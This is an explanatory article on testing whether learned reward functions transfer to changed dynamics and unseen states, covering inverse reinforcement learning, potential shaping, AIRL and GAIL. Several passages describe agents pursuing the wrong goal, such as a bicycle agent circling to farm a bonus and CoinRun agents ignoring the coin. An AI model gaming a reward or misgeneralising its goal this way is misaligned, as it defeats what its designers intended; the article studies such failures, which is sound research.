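# Testing learned rewards for transfer to changed dynamics and unseen states

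## Why a learned reward is tested outside its training environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or step. This function is easy to write for chess because the rules already define a win, but most practical tasks have no such definition of success. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even for pushing a peg into a hole, engineers usually have to learn the reward from data when the robot works from camera images. A learned reward is a reward function that an algorithm infers from demonstrations, from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, or from a reward that a designer wrote with particular situations in mind.

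A learned reward can fit all of its training data and still teach an agent the wrong behavior, and the ordinary checks do not reliably catch this. *CriticHack* (2026) examines learned rewards that score a robot's camera recordings. Engineers commonly trust such a reward if it scores successes above failures and the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Rewards in the study passed both checks while training made the robot act on the wrong object more often, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Handling the wrong object looks like progress on camera, so those attempts scored higher than competing ones. This can happen without any change to the environment. Changes to the environment leave more room for error, and researchers have built tests to detect such errors directly.

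### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built an MDP from the roads around Pittsburgh to study how taxi drivers choose their routes. Their MDP illustrates most of the model's parts.

- The states are the situations the agent can be in. In Pittsburgh these are over 300,000 road segments.
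- The actions are the choices open to the agent in each state, here 900,000 possible moves at intersections.
- The dynamics, or transition law, give the probability of each next state after an action in a state. In the Pittsburgh model a left turn always leads onto the same road. On ice it might end in a ditch one time in twenty.
- The reward gives a number to each state or step. For taxis it is a negative number, a cost that combines time, fuel, stress and the like.
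- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 now.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always take the interstate if there is a ramp". The return of a policy π is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, averaged over chance:

G(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

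With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a taxi that receives a reward of −1 on each of three segments and then arrives has a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. An optimal policy has the highest return of any policy.

### Inferring a reward from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an unknown reward from an expert's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is near-optimal for that reward, whereas reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, and inferred how undesirable the drivers found a mile of local road or a hard left turn.

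Real drivers make mistakes, and no sensible reward makes every recorded trip exactly optimal. The maximum-entropy model of an expert therefore makes good routes likely instead of certain. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as probable. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their opening stretch. Their model gives each route a third. A model that divides the probability junction by junction gives a half to the route that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others, although the rewards are the same.

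Where outcomes are uncertain, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a causal version of the model, which counts the randomness in the expert's choices but not the randomness of the world. Both versions treat the expert's errors as random, but some errors are systematic. If a driver avoids a tunnel every day because of an outdated belief about its traffic, an algorithm built on either version would tend to infer that the driver dislikes tunnels.

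A good fit to past behaviour is weak evidence about what drivers want. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers on 7,403 trips held out from training. The model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. But the held-out trips ran over the same roads as the training trips. The comparison is therefore evidence that the inferred costs predict drivers' routes on the roads as they were, but it doesn't show which routes those costs would favour after a bridge closed.

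### The claim under test

The usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the drivers' turns is that a reward describes the goal, while a policy describes one way of reaching it under one set of conditions. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If a bridge closes, a copied policy still drives up to the barrier, but an agent that plans with the right reward finds a detour, even if no driver in the data took it. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) examine this belief by asking whether engineers could take a reward learned from one car in one city and use it to train a policy for another car in another city.

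Testing a learned reward outside its training environment matters only if someone plans to reuse the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that if the environment stays exactly the same, one can keep the policy from training and discard the reward. They add that a method useful only in this case has learned a policy and should not be described as learning a reward.

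*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that reward functions, learned or handwritten, often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. In its worked example, even a slight mixture leads to poor performance as measured by the true reward, which defines success. Such a reward may transfer poorly because a means that works under one set of dynamics may not work under another. Suppose the bridge was always the quick way across, and the learned reward came to include a small bonus for being on it. The bonus does little harm while the bridge is quick, but it draws taxis into the queue once the bridge jams.

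### New dynamics and unseen features

An environment's dynamics can change while every state in it stays familiar. For example, when snow falls on a town that a driver knows well, the streets and the destination are the same, but the car takes longer to stop and can't climb some hills. A reward that describes the goal should still apply, because the goal hasn't changed and the training data came from the same streets.

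An environment can also contain unseen features, which are properties of states that never appeared or never varied in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that encounters lava when its designer had considered only grass and dirt. Fitting the old data more carefully will not help, because none of the data bear on lava, and the value the learned reward gives it depends only on how the algorithm fills gaps in the data. The most we can reasonably expect is for the learning method to mark such values as uncertain, so that the agent can keep away or ask for guidance.

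In practice, changed dynamics and unseen states are hard to separate. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, which the user prefers in that order. The learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and the mistake has no effect. If something then blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Only the dynamics have changed, but an expert who always went to A never showed whether she preferred B or C. Gleave and Toyer note more generally that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Some differ only in ways that never alter the optimal policy, such as a change of scale or potential shaping (an added term that cancels out over a whole path). Others make different behaviour optimal, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached.

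### A wrong reward, or a policy that generalises badly

An agent can behave badly in a new environment even if its reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,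 give further examples from deep learning systems in various domains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts this with goal misspecification, where the reward itself misses what people want, and notes that a system can suffer from both.

A faulty reward and a policy that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward can produce the same behavior. In another game, Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although this earned it no extra reward. A reward function that mistakenly rewarded keys could have led to the same behavior, so watching the agent would not reveal which fault was responsible.

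Training further policies on a reward does reveal whether the reward itself is at fault. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, agents trained on the same reward went for the coin far more often. If a learned reward were instead given for touching the right-hand wall, agents trained on it would keep running to the wall however varied the levels were.

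### The retraining test

The retraining test rests on this reasoning. According to Gleave and colleagues, researchers have judged learned rewards by training policies on them since the earliest work on IRL. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) refined the practice by changing the environment after the reward is learned from demonstrations and before a new policy is trained on it.

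1. Choose a true reward and train an expert policy on it. Record the expert's behaviour, and hide the true reward from the learning algorithm.
2. Run the learning algorithm on the recordings to obtain a learned reward.
3. Freeze the learned reward, so that nothing later can alter it.
4. Change the environment, for instance by moving a wall in a maze or disabling two legs of a four-legged robot.
5. Train a new policy in the changed environment, with the learned reward as its only guide.
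6. Run the new policy and score it by the true reward.

Preference-based methods learn a reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours instead of from recordings. Freezing the reward matters because many algorithms train a reward and a policy together, and each adapts to the other. McKinney and colleagues also start the new policy from random parameters. A previously trained policy retains learned behaviour that can hide a fault in the reward.

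The score needs a yardstick. Suboptimality, or regret, is the gap between the best possible return and the return of the policy under test:

SubOpt(π) = max_π′ G(π′) − G(π)

A policy's suboptimality is the highest return any policy π′ can achieve in the test environment minus the policy's own return there, with both returns measured by the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this quantity to define transfer, after adding a regularising term such as an entropy bonus to the return. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, the best policy for the learned reward has a suboptimality of at most ε. This standard is demanding, and an experiment with one altered maze tests only one law in the set. The definition also keeps the states and actions fixed, so it covers changed dynamics but not new kinds of state.

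To put numbers on the example of A, B and C, suppose a robot chooses one of three doors, once. The true reward is 10 behind door A, 6 behind B and 1 behind C. The learned reward swaps the last two values, giving 1 for B and 6 for C. With all doors open, a policy trained on either reward picks A, so the suboptimality is 0. If door A is then locked, so that a robot which tries it gets nothing, the best available true return is 6. A new policy trained on the learned reward picks C and earns 1, so its suboptimality is 6 − 1 = 5.

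| Policy | True return, all doors open | True return, door A locked | Suboptimality, door A locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Carried over from training unchanged | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Random choice of door | 5.67 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

With door A locked, the robot does better with the learned reward than with the policy carried over from training, but worse than if it chose at random. A researcher who looked only at the rows for the learned reward and the carried-over policy might report a success.

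### What each control rules out

A low test score can result from a bad reward, but also from a changed task that is impossible or too hard for the training algorithm. Experimenters check whether the task is the problem by training another policy in the changed environment on the true reward. On the robot with two disabled legs, Fu and colleagues report a score of 315.5 for that policy and 130.3 for the one trained on the best learned reward. The training algorithm could therefore learn the task much better than it did with the learned reward.

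In real experiments, researchers also use the return of the policy trained on the true reward in place of the unknown maximum in the formula, but that policy can fall short of the maximum. Gleave and colleagues ran a version of the maze test in which scores are negative and closer to zero is better. In the altered maze, the policy trained on the true reward scored −6.59, while the policy trained on a reward learned from preferences scored −5.04. With −6.59 as the maximum, the formula gives the second policy a negative suboptimality.

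This control also misses cases where an algorithm can optimise the true reward but fails to optimise a learned one that describes the goal correctly. Gleave and colleagues call the result a false negative. *STARC* (2023) objects to testing by retraining partly for this reason and partly because it takes a lot of computation. Scoring both policies by the learned reward as well would help. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher even on the learned reward, the optimiser has failed and the experiment has not yet tested the learned reward.

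Returns have no natural zero, so a random policy's return is used as a floor for comparison. On a pendulum task, Fu and colleagues report −179.6 for the expert and −654.5 for random actions, so a score of −200 is close to expert play. The floor also helps identify tests that no reward could fail. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy there has the same return, so every learned reward passes with a suboptimality of zero. A random policy would reveal this problem by matching the return of the policy trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues list random scores for their unmodified tasks but not with the transfer results, so the 130.3 can be compared with a ceiling but not a floor.

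Policy transfer means running the trained policy in the changed environment without retraining it. If the policy still does well, the change was too mild to test the learned reward, since copying the expert would have been enough. Disabling the robot's legs was a large enough change. A policy from GAIL, an algorithm that imitates the expert without recovering a reward, was near-optimal on the intact robot but scored −58.8 on the disabled one. Policy transfer is still a weak baseline for the learned reward, because only the retrained policy has practiced in the new environment, and some of the gap between the two policies comes from that practice. The effect can be large enough that, in the locked-door example, even a policy retrained on a wrong reward does better than the transferred one.

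The last control, retraining in the unchanged environment, separates a reward that fails to transfer from one that never worked. In the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the algorithm of Fu and colleagues, restricted to rewards that depend only on the state, trained a policy alongside its reward. That policy scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 obtained with the true reward. New policies trained on the frozen reward scored −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 in the altered one. Testing only in the altered maze would have led to the wrong conclusion that the moved wall caused the failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable on the steps taken by the policy trained with it, but poor on the different steps taken by a policy starting from scratch. McKinney and colleagues found the same problem in rewards learned from preferences, where a policy trained alongside the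 reward could do well while a new one did badly in the same environment.

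## What demonstrations in one environment leave undetermined

Many rewards fit an expert's demonstrations in one environment, and some of them lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. Which rewards do this is fairly well understood mathematically, although two of the best-known theorems about it need correcting.

### Potential shaping

The most important family of such rewards comes from attempts to speed up reinforcement learning. Designers often add bonuses for progress, which can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen simplifies the problem to a row of states in which every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal earns a bonus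 of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back together earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′:

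R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row of states, the potential rises by 3 with each state closer to the goal. A step back now subtracts the 3 that the step forward added, so the round trip gives a total reward of −2, as it did without a bonus.

The same cancellation happens on every path. Over the first two steps, the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

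and the potential of the middle state drops out. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks to nothing as n grows. (If episodes end, the final state gets a potential of zero.) Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays as it was. Nothing in this argument depends on the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics.

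Designers can add potential-based shaping to a reward without changing the optimal policy, but the same property is a problem for IRL. Suppose an expert has two actions in some state, one worth 0.81 in discounted future reward and the other worth 0. Shaping with a potential Φ of 5 in that state changes the values to −4.19 and −5. A perfect expert still takes the first action. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of an imperfect expert, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes the first action about 69% of the time under either reward, because the probability depends only on the gap of 0.81 between the values. More demonstrations would estimate the 69% more precisely but would never reveal Φ.

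In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of 400 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain that, for maximum-entropy experts, potential shaping accounts for all of the missing 100, with one free number per state. A perfectly optimal expert reveals even less, because the demonstrations show which action is best but not by how much.

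### Two corridors that change places

If potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics, it is not obvious why ignorance of Φ should spoil transfer. The reason is that many learned rewards have no access to the next state. They score a state and an action. If each action a in state s has one certain outcome T(s, a), an algorithm can fit the expert's behaviour equally well with

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

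During training, this gives the same numbers as ordinary shaping. But T is the training environment's transition law, and the learned reward still contains it after the environment changes.

An agent starts in state S, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going left takes it to L and then to the goal G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right takes it to a dead end D, where the episode ends with no reward. The value of a state is the best return available from it, which is 1 at G, 0.9 at L, 0.81 at S and 0 at D.

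Let Φ be these values. The learned reward for going left from S is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and for going right it is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. Every other step earns 0, including the one at the goal. An agent trained on this reward goes left, as the expert did.

The corridors then swap places, so left leads to D and right leads to L and then G. The learned reward still subtracts 0.81 for going right, so the retrained agent goes left and earns a true return of 0 instead of a possible 0.81.

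| Reward used for retraining | Return for left (now to D) | Return for right (now to L and G) | Agent goes | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, 1 at G | 0 | 0.81 | right | 0.81 |
| Shaped reward tied to the action | 0 | −0.81 | left | 0 |
| Shaped reward tied to the actual next state | −0.81 | 0 | right | 0.81 |

The last row still uses the potentials from the old layout, but this does no harm because the penalty of 0.81 applies on arrival at D, so it moves when D moves.

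Under new dynamics T′, the action-based reward differs from a harmless shaped reward by γ[Φ(T(s, a)) − Φ(T′(s, a))]. This difference adds 0.81 to going left and subtracts 0.81 from going right, which shifts the comparison toward left by 1.62, more than the true advantage of 0.81 for going right. If the potentials had been half as large, the two actions would have tied, and with anything smaller the agent would have gone right. An entangled reward can therefore pass a retraining test when the entangled part is small, or when the change in dynamics leads the agent to states with potentials similar to those it reached before.

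Learning algorithms do arrive at potentials equal to the values. The resulting reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value under the best policy, is known as the advantage. It measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of their IRL algorithm, AIRL, recovers the advantage when it scores single pairs of states and actions. They describe the advantage as a heavily entangled reward, because its score for each action depends on what the best policy would do in the training environment.

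For a maximum-entropy expert, the advantage is also the log probability that the expert takes the action, so training a new agent on this kind of reward amounts to imitation. Klassen notes that setting Φ to the optimal value would make learning easy for a designer's agent, since every state then has an optimal value of zero and the agent no longer has to plan ahead. This becomes a disadvantage when the dynamics change, because the planning built into the reward was for the old environment.

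### When a state-only reward is enough

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues propose making the learned reward a function of the current state alone. Such a reward can't penalize going right, because it doesn't depend on the action. In the corridors, an agent retrained with a reward of 1 at G goes right.

They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of them. Their Theorem 5.1 says that a learned reward r′(s) is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if three conditions hold:

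- The true reward r(s) is state-only.
- The learned reward gives the right optimal policy in training, in the sense that its action values differ from the true ones only by some function f(s) of the state.
- The training dynamics satisfy a "decomposability condition".

The proof begins by writing the learned reward as

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

which is potential shaping again, with f as the potential and an average over next states. Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so the average of f over next states can't depend on it either. If each action has a certain outcome, every state that the agent can reach in one step from s must have the same f. The decomposability condition then spreads this equality through the environment. Two states count as linked if some state leads to both of them in one step, and the condition requires a chain of links between any two states. It follows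 that f is constant and r′ equals r plus a constant. The constant does no harm as long as the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts.

The condition rules out environments that force the agent to cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. An appendix to the paper, in the proof of a different theorem, describes an agent that goes from S to either A or B and always returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. With γ = 0.9, a state-only reward of 9 in S, −9 in A and −11 in B fits just as well. A round trip through A earns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the alternative and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward, and a round trip through B earns −0.9 under both. But if the dynamics change so that the action for B keeps the agent in S, an agent trained on the alternative reward stays there forever and earns a true reward of 0. During training the agent was in S at every second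 step whatever it did, so its behaviour gave no evidence against the reward of 9 in S. If the agent could have stayed in S during training, S would have been linked to A and B, and the alternative would no longer have fitted.

The corridors violate the condition too. A reward of 0.9 at L and 0 at G fits the training behaviour perfectly and still works after the swap, but it would fail if L became a dead end and D opened onto the goal. The success of the state-only reward in the table therefore depends on the 1 being in the right place, which the demonstrations didn't guarantee.

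Theorem 5.1 is false as stated when outcomes are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample, though they use it to make another point. Their environment has two states, and whatever the agent does, the next state is the first with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. The true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. Each state can lead to both, so the decomposability condition holds. But because actions don't affect the next state, the reward with its sign reversed explains the expert's behavior equally well. If the dynamics change so that actions do affect the next state, an agent trained on the reversed reward avoids the second state when it should seek it.

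The error in the proof is inferring equal values of f from equal averages of f, which is valid only when outcomes are certain. The theorem would hold under the stronger condition that only a constant potential has an average over next states that never depends on the action. In practice, the agent's choices must have had enough influence on where it went during training.

### Whether a transferable reward must be state-only

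Theorem 5.2 is the reverse claim, that a learned reward r′(s, a, s′) must be a function of the state alone if it is disentangled for all dynamics. The potential shaping of Ng and colleagues gives a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a true state-only reward r(s), with any Φ that varies between states, lowers the action values by Φ(s) in every environment, which is the relation the theorem assumes. The shaped reward is therefore disentangled for all dynamics, yet it depends on the next state.

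The proof of Theorem 5.2 is meant to show that any dependence on the action or the next state lets some dynamics change the optimal policy, but it covers only one reward, in the environment with S, A and B and with γ = 1. That reward is 1 for the action that leads to A, −1 for the action that leads to B, and 0 for returning to S. Fu and colleagues then swap the destinations of the two actions. The retrained agent keeps choosing the action that used to lead to A, so it keeps ending up in B. This is the corridor example in another form, and it shows that an action-based reward can fail. But this reward comes from potentials of 0, 1 and −1 for S, A and B. If the same potentials are tied to the actual next state, the agent receives 1 for arriving in A, so after retraining it switches actions and gets there.

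A narrower version of the theorem holds for learned rewards that depend only on the state and the action. When the dynamics send all the actions in a state to the same next state, a true state-only reward makes those actions equally good. The learned reward does too only if it is the same for each of them. Since this applies to every state, the learned reward must be state-only. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a related result for maximum-entropy experts, that a state-action reward can transfer exactly across a broad range of dynamics only if the data determine it up to a constant.

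Rewards that can depend on the next state can differ by more than potential shaping and rescaling and still rank policies the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a reward that is nonzero only for one action in one state, where it is 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another. A second reward swaps these two values. Both rank policies by how much they use that action, discounted over time, so they agree under all dynamics, even though potential shaping and rescaling can't turn one into the other.

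### Reward that shifts between outcomes

Shaping with the actual next state is safe, but a reward learned on the state, the action and the next state can differ from the true reward in other ways too. Behaviour depends only on the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes, so demonstrations don't determine the reward for each outcome. Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution for a change to these individual rewards that keeps their average the same, after S′, the usual symbol for a random next state.

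Suppose a driver can take a bridge that is jammed half the time or a tunnel that is always worth 0.8. The true reward is 2 for a clear bridge and 0 for a jam, an average of 1, so the driver takes the bridge. A learned reward of 0 for a clear bridge and 2 for a jam has the same average and leads to the same choice. Then traffic grows and the bridge jams nine times out of ten. The bridge is now worth 0.2 under the true reward but 1.8 under the learned one. An agent retrained on the learned reward therefore still takes the bridge, and earns an average true reward of 0.2 instead of the 0.8 it would get from the tunnel.

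Rewards can be redistributed even more freely when an outcome never occurs in training, because that outcome's reward can then be any number. In the original corridors, going right never led to L. A learned reward could assign −100 to going right into L without affecting the fit, and after the swap the agent would avoid that step. Shaping with the next state worked in the table because it happened to assign the right reward to a step that no expert had taken.

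Theorem 52 of Skalse and Abate generalises these cases. It covers any model of the expert for which S′-redistribution leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, including perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. If the new dynamics differ from the training dynamics in even one state, some pair of rewards gives the same predicted behaviour under the training dynamics but different optimal policies under the new ones. By Theorem 53, the rewards compatible with any given behaviour can be as far apart under the new dynamics as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

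A tiny change in the dynamics can matter this much because nothing limits the size of the redistribution. For example, a learned reward could add 100 to the bridge's true reward for a clear crossing and subtract 100 for a jam. The average is still 1 when jams happen half the time. If the chance of a jam rises to 51%, the bridge is truly worth 0.98 and remains the better choice, but its learned value is 0.49 × 102 − 0.51 × 100 = −1.02, so the agent switches to the tunnel.

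These theorems rule out a guarantee, which is different from predicting failure. They say that a bad reward fits the data for every possible true reward, but not that an algorithm will choose one, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would probably avoid a bonus of 100 with a matching penalty. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards can help, provided that both the true reward and the learned reward belong to the restricted class. For a reward on states and actions, Theorem 52 no longer applies, because there are no next states between which to shift reward. What remains is shaping by the expected potential of the next state,

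r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where the average uses the training dynamics. This is the form that failed in the corridors. For rewards in this class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do prove a condition under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. That doesn't contradict Theorem 53, which allows rewards that depend on the next state and have no limit on their size.

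### A changed discount factor

An agent may also discount the future differently from the expert, even if nothing else changes. Potential shaping cancels because the γ in the shaping term matches the γ in the return. If the expert's discount factor is γ₁ and the new agent's is γ₂, each visit to a state s′ leaves a term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) that acts as an extra reward for being in s′.

In the original corridors, let the dead end D have a potential of 100 and every other state a potential of 0. Stepping into D adds a reward of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the end of the episode subtracts 100. An expert with γ = 0.9 discounts that penalty to 90, which cancels the reward, so the expert still goes left. An agent with γ = 0.89 discounts the penalty to 89, so entering D has a net value of 1. The agent goes right because going left is worth only 0.89² ≈ 0.79.

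Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general (Theorems 54 and 55). Whenever the two discount factors differ and the agent's actions affect where it goes, the demonstrations do not determine the optimal policy for the new factor, and the rewards that fit the demonstrations can again be as far apart as the measure allows. People's discount factors are not known in advance, so an IRL algorithm usually has to assume one. Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong assumption about the discount factor or the dynamics can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

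### The price of ignoring actions

The state-only restriction removes much of this ambiguity by assuming that the expert cares only about which state it is in. Many tasks don't fit that assumption. A driver may dislike hard turns, a robot's motors use energy, and a nurse may care how a patient is moved as well as where the patient ends up.

Demonstrations sometimes reveal that a state-only reward doesn't match the demonstrator's behavior. If a driver stops in the same place whether braking gently or sharply, a state-only reward gives the two actions the same value. If the driver almost always brakes gently, that is evidence that the reward should depend on actions. An algorithm that learns a state-only reward will fit this data poorly, and whoever runs it can notice.

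When each action leads to a different state, demonstrations cannot show whether the reward depends on the action or the state. Suppose a taxi driver comes to a junction where a hard left turn leads to Mill Street and going straight leads to Park Street. Both streets are equally good routes to the destination, but the driver dislikes hard turns, so the true reward for one is −2, and the driver goes straight. A state-only reward of −2.22 for being on Mill Street also fits this choice, since it comes to about −2 after one step of discounting with γ = 0.9. If the streets then swap places, so that the hard left leads to Park Street, an agent trained on the state-only reward turns left to avoid Mill Street and receives a true reward of −2. An agent trained on an action-based reward of −2 for the turn would go straight.

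This is the same kind of swap as in the corridors, with the opposite result. The state-only reward transferred when the expert wanted to reach a place, and the action-based reward transferred when the expert disliked a manoeuvre. In each case the other reward failed. The original demonstrations look alike in both cases because the expert chooses one direction over another, so deciding whether to restrict the reward to states requires knowledge of the task or demonstrations from a second environment where the same actions lead to different places.

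## Retraining experiments with simulated robots

Fu and colleagues built the state-only restriction into an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and tested it on simulated robots. Later researchers reused the two altered environments from that work, a maze with a moved wall and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. The results give the restriction some support, but research groups have reported very different scores on nominally the same task.

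### How AIRL learns a reward

AIRL trains a policy to behave like the expert, and alongside it a discriminator, a classifier that looks at a single step of behaviour and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the policy. Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The algorithm knows this number and simply inserts it, so the only thing it has to learn is the function f. Training repeats four steps:

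1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D moves towards 1 on the expert's steps and towards 0 on the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).
4. Update the policy to collect more of this reward.

Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 75% of the time and the current policy does so 25% of the time. Suppose f has already reached log 0.75 for left and log 0.25 for right. For a left turn, D is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. For a right turn, D is 0.25 and the reward is about −1.1, so the policy starts turning left more often. Once it turns left 75% of the time, D is 0.5 for both turns, so both rewards are 0 and the policy stops changing.

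At that point f equals the log probability of the expert's action. For a maximum-entropy expert this is the advantage, the same reward that sent the agent into the dead end when the corridors swapped places. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward Fu and colleagues want, and h is a potential tied to the actual next state. The split is useful because f must end up equal to the advantage, which contains the state values of the training environment. Without h, g would have to include those values. Fu and colleagues show that if g depends only on the current state, it equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the state values plus a constant. Their result assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that the environment meets the decomposability condition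 of Theorem 5.1.

In the corridors, let g be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let h be the state values (0.81 at S, 0.9 at L, 1 at the goal and 0 at D). Then f equals the advantage of each action from S, which is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 for going left and 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 for going right.

For transfer, the researcher keeps g and discards h, because h's bonuses favor the old route and would mislead a policy that is still learning. Keeping h would not change the best policy in the new environment, since shaping terms based on the actual next state cancel under any dynamics.

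### Why GAIL leaves no reward to reuse

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, trains a policy against a discriminator, as AIRL does, but puts no structure on the discriminator. In the junction example, once the policy turns left 75% of the time, GAIL's best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both left and right. A new policy trained on that output would get the same reward whatever it did. AIRL's discriminator also outputs 0.5 at this point, but only because the policy's probabilities cancel against f, which is still log 0.75 for left and log 0.25 for right.

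GAIL and AIRL with a reward on states and actions perform similarly when the robot is unchanged. Using 50 demonstrations on the intact four-legged robot, called the ant, Fu and colleagues report average scores of 1,358.7 for GAIL and 1,238.6 for this version of AIRL, compared with 1,537.9 for the expert. AIRL with a state-only reward averaged 1,089.3, so restricting the reward to states, which should help transfer, lowered the score in the original environment.

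### The three original tests

The simplest test used random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in state 0. Fu and colleagues learned one reward that depended only on the state and another that depended on both state and action, then drew new transition probabilities at random and computed a policy for each reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the policy from the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

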